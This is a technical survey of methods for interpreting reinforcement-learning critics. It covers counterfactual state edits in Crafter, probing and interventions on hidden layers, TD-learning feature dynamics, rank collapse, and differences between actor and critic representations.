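To check the generator, Rupprecht and colleagues had agents play from its reconstructions of real frames. The Pong agent scored 14 on both real and reconstructed frames, but the Q\*bert agent's score fell from 64 to 31, so the Q\*bert reconstructions must have lost details that the agent needed. Of the generated states, 73% differed from the closest training frame in more than a fifth of their pixels. Such new states can expose faults that don't appear in recorded play, but a critic's estimate may be meaningless on a frame unlike any it was trained on. Generated states are therefore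 most useful for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers can test with controlled edits or rollouts.

### Six orderings in Crafter

Naderi and colleagues trained a PPO agent for 100 billion steps and tested the critic from its 10-billion-step checkpoint. They used this checkpoint to record 10,000 new episodes, which had a median length of 632 steps. The agent collected a diamond in 35% of them.

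In the diamond test, they took the state just before the agent first collected a diamond and made four versions of it, with or without the diamond and with or without the iron pickaxe needed to mine it. They excluded states where the agent carried enough material to make another pickaxe. The iron test used the same design with iron and a stone pickaxe. In the plant test, they replaced a ripe plant, which the agent can eat, with an unripe one.

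The water test used eight versions of each state, with health at 2 or 9, the agent's internal water level at 0 or 9, and water either visible or absent. Let $\Delta(h, r)$ be the amount that visible water adds to the value at health $h$ and water level $r$. The expected ordering was

$$\Delta(2,0) > \max\{0,\ \Delta(2,9),\ \Delta(9,0),\ \Delta(9,9)\}$$

which means that water should add the most when the agent is both weak and thirsty. The food test did the same with cows and hunger.

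The last column gives the success rate of a critic whose estimates for the different versions are in random order.

| Test | Cases | Expected result | Success rate | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 10,000 | late-game inventory lowers the value of both an early and a late observation | 89.1% | 25% |
| Diamond | 3,483 | diamond with iron pickaxe is highest of four | 95.6% | 25% |
| Iron | 6,567 | iron with stone pickaxe is highest of four | 87.7% | 25% |
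| Plant | 1,883 | ripe plant is above unripe plant | 99.3% | 50% |
| Water | 9,473 | water adds most at low health and low water | 82.3% | 23.4% |
| Food | 9,692 | cows add most at low health and low food | 83.2% | 23.4% |

If four values are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, each is the highest a quarter of the time. The inventory test makes two separate comparisons, each with a 50% probability of passing by chance, so the chance rate is again 25%. In the water and food tests, $\Delta(2,0)$ must be the largest of four differences and positive. The largest is positive with probability $1 - (1/2)^4 = 15/16$, and each of the four is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance rate is $15/64$, or 23.4%.

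Most failures in the water and food tests involved health. Visible water added more to the critic's value estimate for a weak, thirsty agent than for an equally weak one with plenty of water in 98.5% of states. It added more than for a healthy, thirsty agent in only 85.6% of states. The figures for food were 99.8% and 83.5%.

### The inventory as a progress meter

A pattern in the critic's estimates prompted the inventory test. In one episode, the estimates started high, fell as the agent collected achievements, and stayed near zero until a diamond came into view around step 610. Each achievement is rewarded only once, so the remaining reward shrinks as the agent collects them. But the agent has no memory, so Naderi and colleagues suspected that the critic was using the inventory to estimate how much reward was left.

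The test paired an observation from 20% of the way through each episode with one from 80% of the way through and swapped their inventories. It swapped all 12 inventory entries together and left the terrain, creatures and health unchanged. In 89.1% of pairs, the critic's value estimate for both observations was lower with the late inventory than with the early one. In 100 pairs, the two inventories were identical, so the swap could not change the estimate. Excluding those pairs raises the rate to 90.0%.

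The critic's use of the inventory is reasonable given its inputs. An agent with an iron pickaxe has already earned the reward for making one, while an agent without one probably hasn't. But if a researcher deletes the pickaxe and leaves the hidden record of achievements unchanged, making another earns no reward. The critic's estimate may then be too high for the edited state, although it would be about right for most real states that look the same. A researcher who compared the estimate with rollouts from the edited state would count this as an error.

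Naderi and colleagues also found that when stone was visible, the critic usually gave the state a lower value if the agent had a wood pickaxe in its inventory, even though the agent needs one to collect stone. Stone is common and collecting it earns a reward only once, so seeing more of it adds little, while the pickaxe indicates that the agent has already made progress.

### Why the agent walked into lava

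Of the 10,000 episodes, 69.0% ended with the agent entering lava. The share was 78.0% when the agent had collected a diamond and 64.2% when it hadn't. In the last state before lava, the critic's estimate was below zero in 71.8% of cases, and the agent was low on food, water or energy in 99.2%. The reward function explains the behaviour without reference to mood, although Naderi and colleagues call states with negative estimates "depressed".

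Entering lava ends the episode without a penalty, while starving carries a penalty of 0.1 for each unit of health lost, up to 0.9 from full health. An agent with no achievements left to collect therefore does better by entering the lava. A distant diamond changes little, because at $\gamma = 0.99$ a diamond the agent is sure to collect in 300 steps is worth only about 0.05, less than the 0.1 penalty for losing one unit of health now.

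The critic's estimate $V_\phi(s)$ also affects how PPO learns this behaviour. Since entering lava gives no reward and ends the episode, the TD error for that step is $0 + \gamma \cdot 0 - V_\phi(s)$. If the estimate is −0.2, the error is +0.2, and PPO makes the step into lava more likely.

Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for any death, including death by lava. It stopped ending episodes this way and became much better at the two hardest achievements, collecting a diamond and eating a plant. This supports the explanation based on reward. However, the new agent's learning rate declined to its final value over 10 billion steps, while the original's declined over 100 billion, so the penalty may not explain all of the improvement.

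### What could produce a high success rate

The success rates are far above chance, but random estimates are a weak baseline. A critic could also pass the diamond test by adding a fixed amount for the diamond and another for the pickaxe, without representing that they are useful together. The values for the two critics below are invented.

| Critic | Neither | Pickaxe only | Diamond only | Both | Diamond adds without pickaxe | Diamond adds with pickaxe |
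|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds fixed amounts | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Recognises the combination | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 |

Both critics pass because "both" has the highest value in each row. To distinguish them, the test should ask whether the diamond adds more when the agent has the pickaxe:

$$\big[V(\text{both}) - V(\text{pickaxe})\big] - \big[V(\text{diamond}) - V(\text{neither})\big] > 0$$

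The inventory result makes the additive explanation less likely, because extra items usually lower this critic's estimates. The water and food tests already compare such differences, so they are better evidence that the critic combines features.

The choice of states also makes the tests easier to pass. In the diamond, iron and plant tests, the version that should have the highest value is always the original state, recorded just before the agent collected the reward. The others are edited and may be unlike anything in the training data. If unfamiliar inputs tend to lower this critic's estimates, it could pass without using any rule about diamonds. One control is to make equally unusual edits that shouldn't affect the value and measure how much they lower the critic's estimate. Another is to start from states without a diamond and add one.

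These states also come only from successful runs, with the agent awake, facing the diamond and one step from the reward. They don't show whether the critic correctly values a diamond at the edge of the screen or behind an obstacle. The iron test excluded another 3,281 states, a third of the total, in which the agent could have made a replacement pickaxe, so its success rate covers a different mix of situations from the diamond test's.

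The replacement tiles aren't neutral either. Naderi and colleagues replaced diamonds and iron with stone, which the agent can mine, and water with grass, which it can walk on. They also replaced ripe plants with unripe ones, which may ripen later. The mean difference in value between ripe and unripe plants was 0.652. Eating a plant gives a reward of 1, so with a discount factor of 0.99, delay alone would explain this difference if the agent were certain to eat the unripe plant about 105 steps later, since $1 - 0.99^{105} \approx 0.65$. Whether the difference is accurate depends on how often this agent returns to eat its plants, which rollouts could measure.

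All the results come from one training run. The 95% interval for the diamond test, 94.9% to 96.3%, covers only variation between this agent's episodes. Another agent trained with the same settings but a different random seed might have learned a different shortcut. Measuring how common these results are would require repeated training runs.

### Does the critic contain a world model?

Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic contains an implicit world model, which they define as knowledge of the environment's dynamics that lets an agent predict the future. The orderings show that the critic's estimates depend on relevant parts of the state, but not that the critic represents what happens after an action.

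A critic can pass the diamond test with one learned conjunction, a feature that is active when a diamond is visible and the agent has an iron pickaxe:

$$V_\phi(s) = b(s) + 0.9 \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{diamond visible}] \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{iron pickaxe held}]$$

where $b(s)$ covers everything else. In training, states with both were often followed by a reward of 1, so a network could learn this product from returns alone. Nothing in the formula represents the diamond leaving the map and entering the inventory. Naderi and colleagues also found that the success rates for these orderings rose during training as the agent became able to collect the item, which is what one would expect if the critic learned the conjunction from rewards.

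Changing the layout while keeping the same objects can separate the two explanations. Suppose a diamond is three squares away, with a clear path in one version and a 12-step detour around water in another. The formula gives both versions the same value. A critic that accounts for movement should discount the diamond by a factor of $0.99^3 \approx 0.97$ in the first and $0.99^{12} \approx 0.89$ in the second. Enclosing the diamond completely should lower its value much more, unless the agent can dig or build its way in, which rollouts would reveal. A critic that passes this test must use more than the conjunction, though it could still have learned path lengths from returns without representing individual moves.

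Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, analyse how much values can reveal about transitions. In a maze with one goal, an optimal value depends only on the distance to the goal, so action values can't show which of several equally distant squares an action leads to. Adding value functions for other rewards can settle the question. For each possible next state $s'$ and reward function $g$, let $M(s',g)$ be the reward on arrival plus the discounted value from there. The transition probabilities must then satisfy

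$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, M(s',g) = Q(s,a,g) \quad \text{for every } g$$

Suppose an action worth 9 can lead only to a treasure room or a cave, and $M$ is 9 for both. Any probabilities for the two outcomes are then consistent with the action's value. A second value function, for damage alone, can determine them. If its $M$ is −4 for the treasure room and 0 for the cave, and the action's damage value is −1, the action must lead to the treasure room with probability 0.25.

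Their method, P-learning, keeps the action values fixed and adjusts a transition model until it satisfies these equations as closely as possible. On a grid of four rooms with deterministic moves, P-learning recovered the transition model almost perfectly from one reward function. It needed four reward functions when the grid was windy and 20 when it included random teleporting. In Reacher, a simulated robot arm, P-learning used four goals that involved only position, and the model it learned was also accurate for velocities. Policies trained entirely inside that model were close to optimal on new goals that required particular velocities.

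A PPO critic estimates state values for one reward, so P-learning can't be applied to it directly. A researcher could freeze the policy and train new networks to estimate action values for each achievement, but a transition model recovered from them would describe those networks, not the critic. Even then, recovering the true transitions would show only that the values contain enough information to reconstruct them, not that the network uses a transition model to compute the values. A table of correct action values for enough rewards would also yield the true transitions without simulating anything.

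Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, make a similar distinction between accurate behaviour and internal structure. A program could predict every noughts-and-crosses position from a lookup table, but they see little use in saying it has a model of the game. They propose that a network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear one, can compute a simplified state of the world from the network's activations. The model counts as learned only if the same kind of function cannot compute that state directly from the input.

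This second condition matters in Crafter because the symbolic input already lists the diamond and the pickaxe, so finding either in the critic's activations wouldn't show that the critic had learned anything. "The agent can mine this diamond" is a better concept to look for, since it depends on a combination of inputs. But Li and colleagues deliberately leave the effects of actions out of their definition, which means a critic could meet it without having a model of transitions. The Crafter tests examine only outputs, so they can't establish even this weaker kind of world model.

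### Regressing the value on human concepts

Counterfactual edits test one factor at a time. To see how a critic's estimates relate to many concepts across ordinary states, a researcher can fit a simple model that predicts the estimates from the concepts.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, did this for a program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero's value head outputs the expected result of the game, between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win. They approximated it by

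$$\hat{v} = \tanh\big(w^\top c + b\big)$$

where $c$ lists the differences between the players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. They fitted the weights on 100,000 positions at each of several points in training. By 128,000 training steps, the weights had come close to the piece values that chess players conventionally use.

They then used broader concepts from Stockfish, a conventional chess program. Material, the overall balance of pieces, began to predict the value at about 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility became useful from about 32,000 steps. Before seeing these results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, examined games between versions of AlphaZero. He concluded that the 32,000-step version understood material much better than the 16,000-step version, and that later improvements came largely from king safety.

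These weights describe associations between concepts and values in the chosen positions. If players with more material usually also have more mobile pieces, the regression can attribute part of the effect of one to the other. Editing a position can separate their effects only if the rules allow one to change without the other. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its king from attack. Moving the queen away prevents the opponent from capturing it but puts the king in check.

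### Probing for a concept and changing it

Another approach is to train a probe, usually a linear model, to predict the concept from the activations of one layer. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses such probes on an agent that plays Sokoban, where a concept could be the number of targets without a box. McGrath and colleagues compared their probes with others trained on the raw input and others trained to predict random numbers. Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the value depends on the concept, because the probe may be detecting something that merely occurs alongside the concept.

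The next step is to change the activations and measure the effect on the value. If $h$ is the layer's activation vector and $u$ is the direction that the probe associates with the concept, the effect of a shift of size $\alpha$ is

$$V_\phi(h + \alpha u) - V_\phi(h)$$

where $V_\phi(h)$ is the output when the rest of the network runs from $h$. In Crafter, $u$ could be the direction for "the agent can mine this diamond". Shifting against it should lower the value about as much as deleting the pickaxe does when a diamond is visible, and should have little effect when there is no diamond. Shifts of the same size in random directions show how much the value changes from the disturbance alone. McGrath and colleagues warn that internal edits can push a network into states that it never reaches in normal use, and that its later computations may then make no sense.

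Recent studies have applied such interventions mainly to policies. *Prism* (2026) examines Go-playing agents that assign each state to one of a set of learned concepts before choosing a move. Replacing the assigned concept with another changed the move in 69.4% of 2,500 trials. In another experiment, the agent made random legal moves whenever a particular concept was active. This cut the win rate from 100% to 51.8% for a concept active in 15.4% of states, but by only 9.4 percentage points for the most common concept, active in 33.0% of states. A concept's frequency is therefore a poor guide to how much the agent's success depends on it. A researcher could adapt the first experiment to a critic by replacing the concept in the same way, recording the change in the critic's value estimate, and comparing it with the difference in measured returns between real states that differ in that concept.

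## What value prediction does to the hidden layers

Before probing a critic for a concept, it helps to know what training on value puts into a hidden layer and what it leaves alone. In most critics, the output is a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer:

$$V(s) = w^\top h(s) + b$$

where $h(s)$ is the vector of activations for state $s$, and $w$ and $b$ are learned weights. The output depends only on how far $h(s)$ extends along $w$. Suppose the layer has two units, $w = (1, 1)$ and $b = 0$. States with activations of (10, 0) and (0, 10) are both worth 10, although they lie 14.1 apart. A state at (10, 1) is only 1 away from the first but is worth 11.

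The difference between two states' values can't exceed the length of $w$ times the distance between their activations. States with very similar activations must therefore have similar values, but states of equal value can have activations any distance apart. A critic could map the five states worth 10 to a single point or to five distant ones. Bellemare, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a single feature equal to the value would be enough for a single policy. Anything else in the layer must have a cause other than the need to output the right value.

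### Maps of DQN's hidden states

Researchers first examined these layers by plotting their activations. DeepMind's 2015 *Nature* paper on DQN included a map of the last hidden layer for states from Space Invaders. The paper used t-SNE, which arranges points in two dimensions so that close neighbours stay close, and coloured each point by its estimated value. Some states that looked different but had similar values appeared near each other. *Graying the Black Box* (Zahavy et al., 2016) coloured similar maps by features of the game and found clusters that matched recognisable stages of play.

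Such maps can help identify groupings to investigate, but they don't show that the network groups states by value, because neighbouring states may share a value, a position on the screen and a stage of the game. Distances between clusters in a t-SNE map also have no reliable meaning. DQN has one output per action, each a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, which constrains that layer more than a single value output would.

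### The set of possible value functions

During training, the policy keeps changing, and the correct values change with it. *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (Dadashi, Ali Taïga and colleagues, 2019) describes all the value functions an agent could have to learn in one environment. It treats a value function as a point with one coordinate per state and examines which points are the value function of some policy.

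Take two states and $\gamma = 0.9$. The first always leads to the second and gives no reward. In the second, the agent either waits for no reward or takes a reward of 1, which ends the episode. If it takes the reward with probability $\mu$ at each step, the second state is worth

$$\frac{\mu}{1 - \gamma(1-\mu)}$$

and the first is worth 0.9 times as much. An agent that takes the reward one time in ten already has values of 0.47 and 0.53, more than half the maximum. As $\mu$ rises from 0 to 1, the pair of values moves along a straight line from (0, 0) to (0.9, 1).

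Dadashi and colleagues prove that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, changing the policy in only one state moves the value function along a straight line, and no state's value rises while another's falls. The line points along that state's column of the successor matrix, which lists the discounted visits to that state from every state. Changing the policy in several states can trace a curve. The set of all possible value functions is a polytope, a shape with flat sides, though it may be non-convex and may intersect itself. Where two of its lines cross, two policies that differ in every state can have the same values, so even a complete and correct value function may not identify the policy.

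### Features that serve many policies

A layer with $d$ features can represent only the value functions in a flat $d$-dimensional slice of this space. Bellemare and colleagues look for the slice whose worst error over all policies is smallest:

$$\min_{h}\ \max_{\pi}\ \min_{w}\ \sum_s \big(h(s)^\top w - V^\pi(s)\big)^2$$

Bellemare and colleagues prove that only certain corners of the polytope matter for the worst case. Each corner belongs to a deterministic policy that maximises $\sum_s c(s)\,V^\pi(s)$ for some set of weights $c(s)$. The weights can be negative, so maximising the sum favours high values in some states and low values in others. They call the value functions of these policies adversarial value functions. With $n$ states and four actions, there are $4^n$ deterministic policies but at most $2^n$ adversarial value functions. Finding the one for a given set of weights is computationally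 hard, so in practice they sample weights at random and search for good policies.

One experiment compared three sets of training targets in a grid of four connected rooms with a goal. For each set, a network with 16 features learned to predict the targets.

| Training targets | What the 16 features looked like |
|---|---|
| Value of one policy that moves at random | the value function or its negative: general distance to the goal and little else |
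| Values of 1,000 random deterministic policies | worse still, because almost all of these policies avoid the goal |
| 1,000 adversarial value functions | rooms, parts of rooms and paths between distant states |

Frozen features trained on one value function were not enough to learn a good policy, even when the layer had more of them. The adversarial features, also frozen, did about as well as proto-value functions, an older family of features derived from the environment's transitions.

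Proto-value functions are patterns that vary smoothly across the states. One way to compute them is to take the successor matrix of a randomly moving agent and keep the main patterns of variation among its columns, without using the task's reward. If a critic's hidden features resemble these patterns, they may reflect only which states are close together, and not what the agent is rewarded for.

### Three states and their eigenvectors

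Consider a corridor with a left, a middle and a right square. The agent moves left or right with equal probability and stays where it is if it walks into a wall. The transition matrix is

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

An eigenvector of $P$ is a pattern of numbers over the squares that keeps its shape when you replace each square's number with the average over the next squares. This averaging multiplies the pattern by its eigenvalue $\lambda$, which can shrink it or flip its sign. The successor matrix multiplies each pattern by $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$, shown here for $\gamma = 0.9$.

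| Pattern (left, middle, right) | Eigenvalue | Factor in the successor matrix | Rate at which TD removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 10 | 0.10 |
| (1, 0, −1) | 0.5 | 1.82 | 0.55 |
| (1, −2, 1) | −0.5 | 0.69 | 1.45 |

The first two patterns are the first two proto-value functions. If the right square gives a reward of 1 per step, the true values are 2.54, 3.10 and 4.36. A weighted sum of these two patterns can match each value to within 0.23.

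The last column concerns learning. Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, analyse an idealised form of TD learning in which the estimates change continuously. The error at time $t$ is then

$$V_t - V^\pi = e^{-t(I - \gamma P)}\,(V_0 - V^\pi)$$

so each pattern in the error fades at its own rate, $1-\gamma\lambda$. Under Monte Carlo regression, every pattern fades at the same rate of 1. Suppose the corridor has no reward, so that the true values are all 0, and the initial estimates are 3, −1 and 1.

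| Estimates | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| TD, time 2 | 1.21 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| TD, time 5 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Monte Carlo, time 2 | 0.41 | −0.14 | 0.14 |
| Monte Carlo, time 5 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.01 |

The Monte Carlo estimates shrink towards 0 but keep their random initial proportions. The TD estimates shrink more slowly, and by time 2 they run in order from left to right, as the squares do. Lyle and Rowland conclude that TD learning learns the structure of the transitions even in an environment with no reward. Someone who found this ordering in a half-trained critic might wrongly conclude that the left square leads to reward.

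### From estimates to hidden features

In a network, the features and the output weights change together. In Lyle and Rowland's model, each state has its own feature vector, which changes at the rate

$$\partial_t h(s) = \alpha\,\bar\delta(s)\,w$$

where $\bar\delta(s)$ is the expected TD error and $\alpha$ is a learning rate. With a single value output, every state's vector therefore moves only along the current $w$. If $w$ stayed fixed, the other directions would keep whatever they contained at initialization. In training, $w$ moves too, and a real network shares its weights across states, so the other directions do change. Even so, the equation gives a good reason to suspect that some of what a probe finds in a trained critic was already there before training.

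The equation also shows that learning can stall when reward is rare. The critic can then fit its targets by setting $w$ close to zero, which almost stops the features from changing.

When many value outputs share one layer, training them moves the layer's features in many directions at once. Lyle and Rowland prove that if the number of outputs is very large, their weights stay fixed and there is no reward, the features come to span the eigenvectors with the highest eigenvalues and also shrink towards zero. Training the outputs on many random rewards prevents this shrinkage. In a four-room grid where the output weights could change, one feature first resembled a smooth eigenvector but later resembled the most jagged one, so the theory for fixed weights does not describe all of training.

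Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the case where the output weights adapt fully to the features at every moment. They train one output per state to predict discounted visits to that state. Monte Carlo regression then finds the top singular vectors of the successor matrix, the patterns that best reconstruct it. TD learning favours the top invariant subspace of $P$, a set of patterns whose next-step averages are combinations of the same patterns. The two methods find the same features if every transition is as likely as its reverse, as in the corridor, but not in most other environments.

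In some environments, TD features never settle. Le Lan and colleagues give the example of three states that lead to one another in a cycle. The constant pattern (1, 1, 1) has the highest eigenvalue, but no invariant set of two patterns includes it. When they trained two features, the pair kept rotating. All the rotated versions were equally good for learning values, so two checkpoints of a critic can have different features even when the policy and the quality of the value estimates are the same.

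These proofs treat the features as a table in which each state's entry changes independently. In *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead analyse real gradient steps in networks with one hidden layer. In their constructed environments, the agent explores at random and the correct targets are quadratic functions of a $d$-dimensional observation. They prove that the first informative TD update already aligns the hidden features with the quadratic part of the target. Updating both layers produces a response to this part that is $2(d+1)$ times as large as the response from updating the output weights alone, or 22 times as large with ten input dimensions.

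Li and colleagues also show that an earlier stage with no reward of its own can learn useful features from a critic's imperfect estimate for a later stage. A critic for early states can therefore begin to form features before the later estimates are accurate. Each stage has a separate network, so the result doesn't cover the interference between stages that would occur in a single shared critic.

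### Effective rank

If the features for many states lie close to a few directions, the layer has fewer usable dimensions than units. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measure this with the effective rank. They put the activations for a batch of states into a matrix and compute its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which measure how strongly the activations extend in each of a set of perpendicular directions. The effective rank is the smallest number of directions that account for 99% of the total:

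$$\min\Big\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i} \ge 0.99\Big\}$$

A layer with eight units might have singular values of 50, 30, 15, 4.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, which add up to 100. The first three add up to 95 and the first four to 99.5, so the effective rank is 4.

Other definitions of rank give different numbers. *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and Dabney, 2022) defines feature rank as the number of singular values above an absolute threshold, after dividing each value by the square root of the number of states. If the eight values above had already been divided in this way and the threshold were 0.01, the feature rank would be 7. If all the activations then shrank by a factor of 10,000, the feature rank would fall to 0, while the effective rank would still be 4. Lyle and colleagues chose an absolute threshold so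 that the measure would detect features that shrink towards zero.

### Rank collapse and loss of capacity

Kumar and colleagues trained Q-networks on fixed datasets and found that the effective rank dropped after an initial period of learning. On Atari games, it often ended between 20 and 100 in a layer of 512 units. Using four times as much data did not prevent the drop, and making more gradient updates per step of experience made it worse. Performance generally fell as the rank fell.

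Several controls suggested that bootstrapping was the cause. The rank still collapsed when the researchers reinitialized the network before each round of fitting and when they evaluated one fixed policy, but not when they trained on Monte Carlo returns. In one of their mathematical models, each round of fitting weakens the fainter patterns in the targets more than the strong ones, and the next round's targets come from the weakened estimates.

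Lyle and colleagues measured a related problem they call capacity loss. They took checkpoints from DQN and two of its successors, trained each for 50,000 steps to match the outputs of randomly initialized networks, and measured the remaining error. In most games, later checkpoints did modestly worse. The feature rank fell consistently only in games with rare rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge. One agent on a version of Pong with fewer rewards made progress only after its features recovered from a collapse. The researchers conclude that an agent needs a high enough feature rank to learn, but that this does not guarantee learning. The four-room features trained on one value function fit this conclusion, because Bellemare and colleagues found that they did not lack rank but still did not support a good policy.

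More recent results weaken the link between low rank and failure. Rank also does not always fall under bootstrapping. In *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an ordinary DQN agent's effective rank rose from about 107 to about 119 out of 128 over some 40 million steps of a small version of Breakout.

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, separated collapse from runaway value estimates in 612 training runs on simulated robots. As a deliberate stress test, they used large critics without normalization and up to 16 updates per step. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, more than three-quarters of the critic's units became dormant (almost inactive), but the agents kept improving. Periodically resetting the critic improved them further, so the collapse may still have hurt performance.

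Rapid growth in the size of the value estimates predicted failure. In 64 runs on Walker2d that differed only in their random seeds, 31 critics diverged within 80,000 steps. Growth measured by step 15,000 separated these critics from the rest with a score of 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The share of dormant units scored 0.38. The drop in rank after learning began scored 0.79, but it started at about the same time as the growth in values, so it may be a symptom of the same process.

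Bu and colleagues also found that a critic's rank was usually highest before training. Some of the later fall may come from the critic learning to treat similar states alike. Kumar and colleagues note that in supervised learning a fall in rank usually helps a network generalize. A low rank is therefore a reason to test a critic's accuracy, but on its own it is weak evidence that the critic is broken.

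### How low rank merges concepts

Low rank affects interpretation even when the critic is accurate. If a layer has collapsed to one direction, health and food may both be readable from it, but their probes will point along the same line. Shifting the activations to lower "health" will then lower "food" by a fixed proportion, so the intervention can't show which of the two the value depends on. Comparing the probes' directions before intervening would reveal the problem. Earlier layers may still represent the two separately, so the comparison is worth repeating there.

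A low effective rank doesn't prove that a particular concept has disappeared. A feature that equals 1 in one state out of 10,000 and 0 elsewhere has a singular value only a hundredth as large as that of a feature that always equals 1, provided the two are otherwise independent. The 99% rule could easily discard the rare feature, even if it is the critic's only signal that lava is adjacent. Effective rank also depends on which states are sampled. A batch of 50 states can't have a rank above 50, and a batch from one room of a maze may have a lower rank than a batch from the whole maze.

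### When a probe is only reading value

A linear probe can always recover the critic's own estimate from the last hidden layer, because the output weights are themselves such a probe. Any concept that correlates with the estimate is therefore partly readable too. If health has a correlation of 0.8 with the estimate, a probe that uses only the estimate explains 64% of the variance in health. The baseline for a health probe is thus a model that predicts health from the critic's output alone. Another option is to test the probe on states with nearly equal estimates, where differences in the estimate can't account for its accuracy.

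An untrained network with the same architecture is a second baseline, since random layers preserve a lot of their input. Variables that don't affect value, such as the colour of a wall, show how much of its input the trained layer passes along regardless of relevance. The figures below are invented and give the share of variance explained in held-out episodes.

| Variable | Critic's output alone | Untrained critic's layer | Trained critic's layer |
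|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Achievements so far | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Wall colour | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

Only the result for health suggests that training made a concept easier to read than its correlation with value would explain. The probe for achievements does no better than the critic's output, and wall colour was just as easy to read before training.

### Comparing checkpoints and seeds

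A result from one checkpoint may not hold at the next. Lyle and Rowland took a sequence of improving policies on a small chain, computed features from the transitions under each policy, and tested how well those features could represent the values of the other policies. Features based on the singular vectors of the successor matrix fit worse the further apart the policies were in the sequence. Eigenvector features combined with the current value function represented the next policy's value function especially well. A probe trained on an early checkpoint can therefore fail on a late one because the policy has changed, even if the critic still represents the concept in some other direction.

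Comparing individual units across checkpoints is also unreliable, because, as with successor features, a layer can mix its features and adjust the output weights without changing any value. It is better to compare the subspaces that the features span. Le Lan and colleagues use a distance that runs from 0 for identical subspaces to 1 for perpendicular ones:

$$1 - \frac{1}{d}\,\mathrm{Tr}(P_1 P_2)$$

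where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the matrices that project onto the two $d$-dimensional subspaces. In the corridor, suppose one critic's features span the patterns (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, −1), and another's span (1, 1, 1) and (1, −2, 1). They share one direction out of two, so the distance is 0.5. Both critics have a rank of 2, but only the first can tell the left square from the right.

The same comparison works across random seeds if the critics process the same states. If a concept is readable in four critics out of five, a researcher can report that proportion and check whether the fifth critic's policy or accuracy differs.

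## Comparing what the policy and the value estimate rely on

An actor and a critic learn from the same experience but can rely on different information. A state's value depends on everything that affects future reward, including things that make no difference to what the agent should do next, so an accurate explanation of the critic's estimate may not explain the agent's choice of action.

### Two levels that begin alike

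Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with two levels of Ninja. Ninja is one of the 16 games in Procgen, a benchmark with randomly generated levels that also includes CoinRun. The goal is always to the right, and reaching it gives a reward of 10. The two levels begin with the same layout against different backgrounds, and the agent should move right in both. A PPO agent finishes the first level in 24 steps and the second in 50. With $\gamma = 0.999$, a common choice for these games, the starting values are

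$$10 \times 0.999^{24} \approx 9.76, \qquad 10 \times 0.999^{50} \approx 9.51$$

A critic that can't tell the levels apart minimises its error by predicting the average, 9.64, for both, which is off by about 0.13 for each. It can remove this error by recognising the level, for instance by learning that a black background goes with a higher value than a blue one. Recognising the level doesn't improve the policy, and the association is useless on a new level because the background doesn't affect the return. Raileanu and Fergus call this the policy-value representation asymmetry.

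Advantages depend much less on the level than values do. Wasting one step at the start lowers the expected return by 0.0098 in the first level and 0.0095 in the second, although the two levels' values differ by 0.25.

In one Ninja level, the value estimate of an agent trained on 200 levels rose almost linearly through the episode. Because the agent sees only part of the level at a time, Raileanu and Fergus conclude that it had memorised how many steps remained. The value estimate of an agent trained on 10,000 levels showed no such trend.

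Raileanu and Fergus also trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels of each game. Agents trained on more levels scored higher on new levels but had larger value errors. They interpret this as a trade-off between accurate values and a general policy when the two share a network. But a larger set of levels is harder to memorise, which could raise the value error even if learning the values and learning the policy don't interfere with each other. Comparing shared and separate networks on the same levels is a better test.

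### What separate networks learn

In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) argue that the optimal representations for an actor and a critic generally differ. They call a representation optimal if it keeps all the information needed for the output while distinguishing as few situations as possible. In their example, an agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. Correct decisions earn more reward than mistakes, and accepting a defective part ends the episode.

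The actor's optimal representation has only two states, "accept" and "reject". The critic's has one state for each possible value, and the value depends on how many parts remain. If each correct decision earns 1 and there is no discounting, a perfect inspector with five parts left is in a state worth 5, whether the current part is good or defective. An agent that knew only this number couldn't tell which parts to accept. Garcin and colleagues conclude that its best policy would be to reject every part, which avoids ending the episode early.

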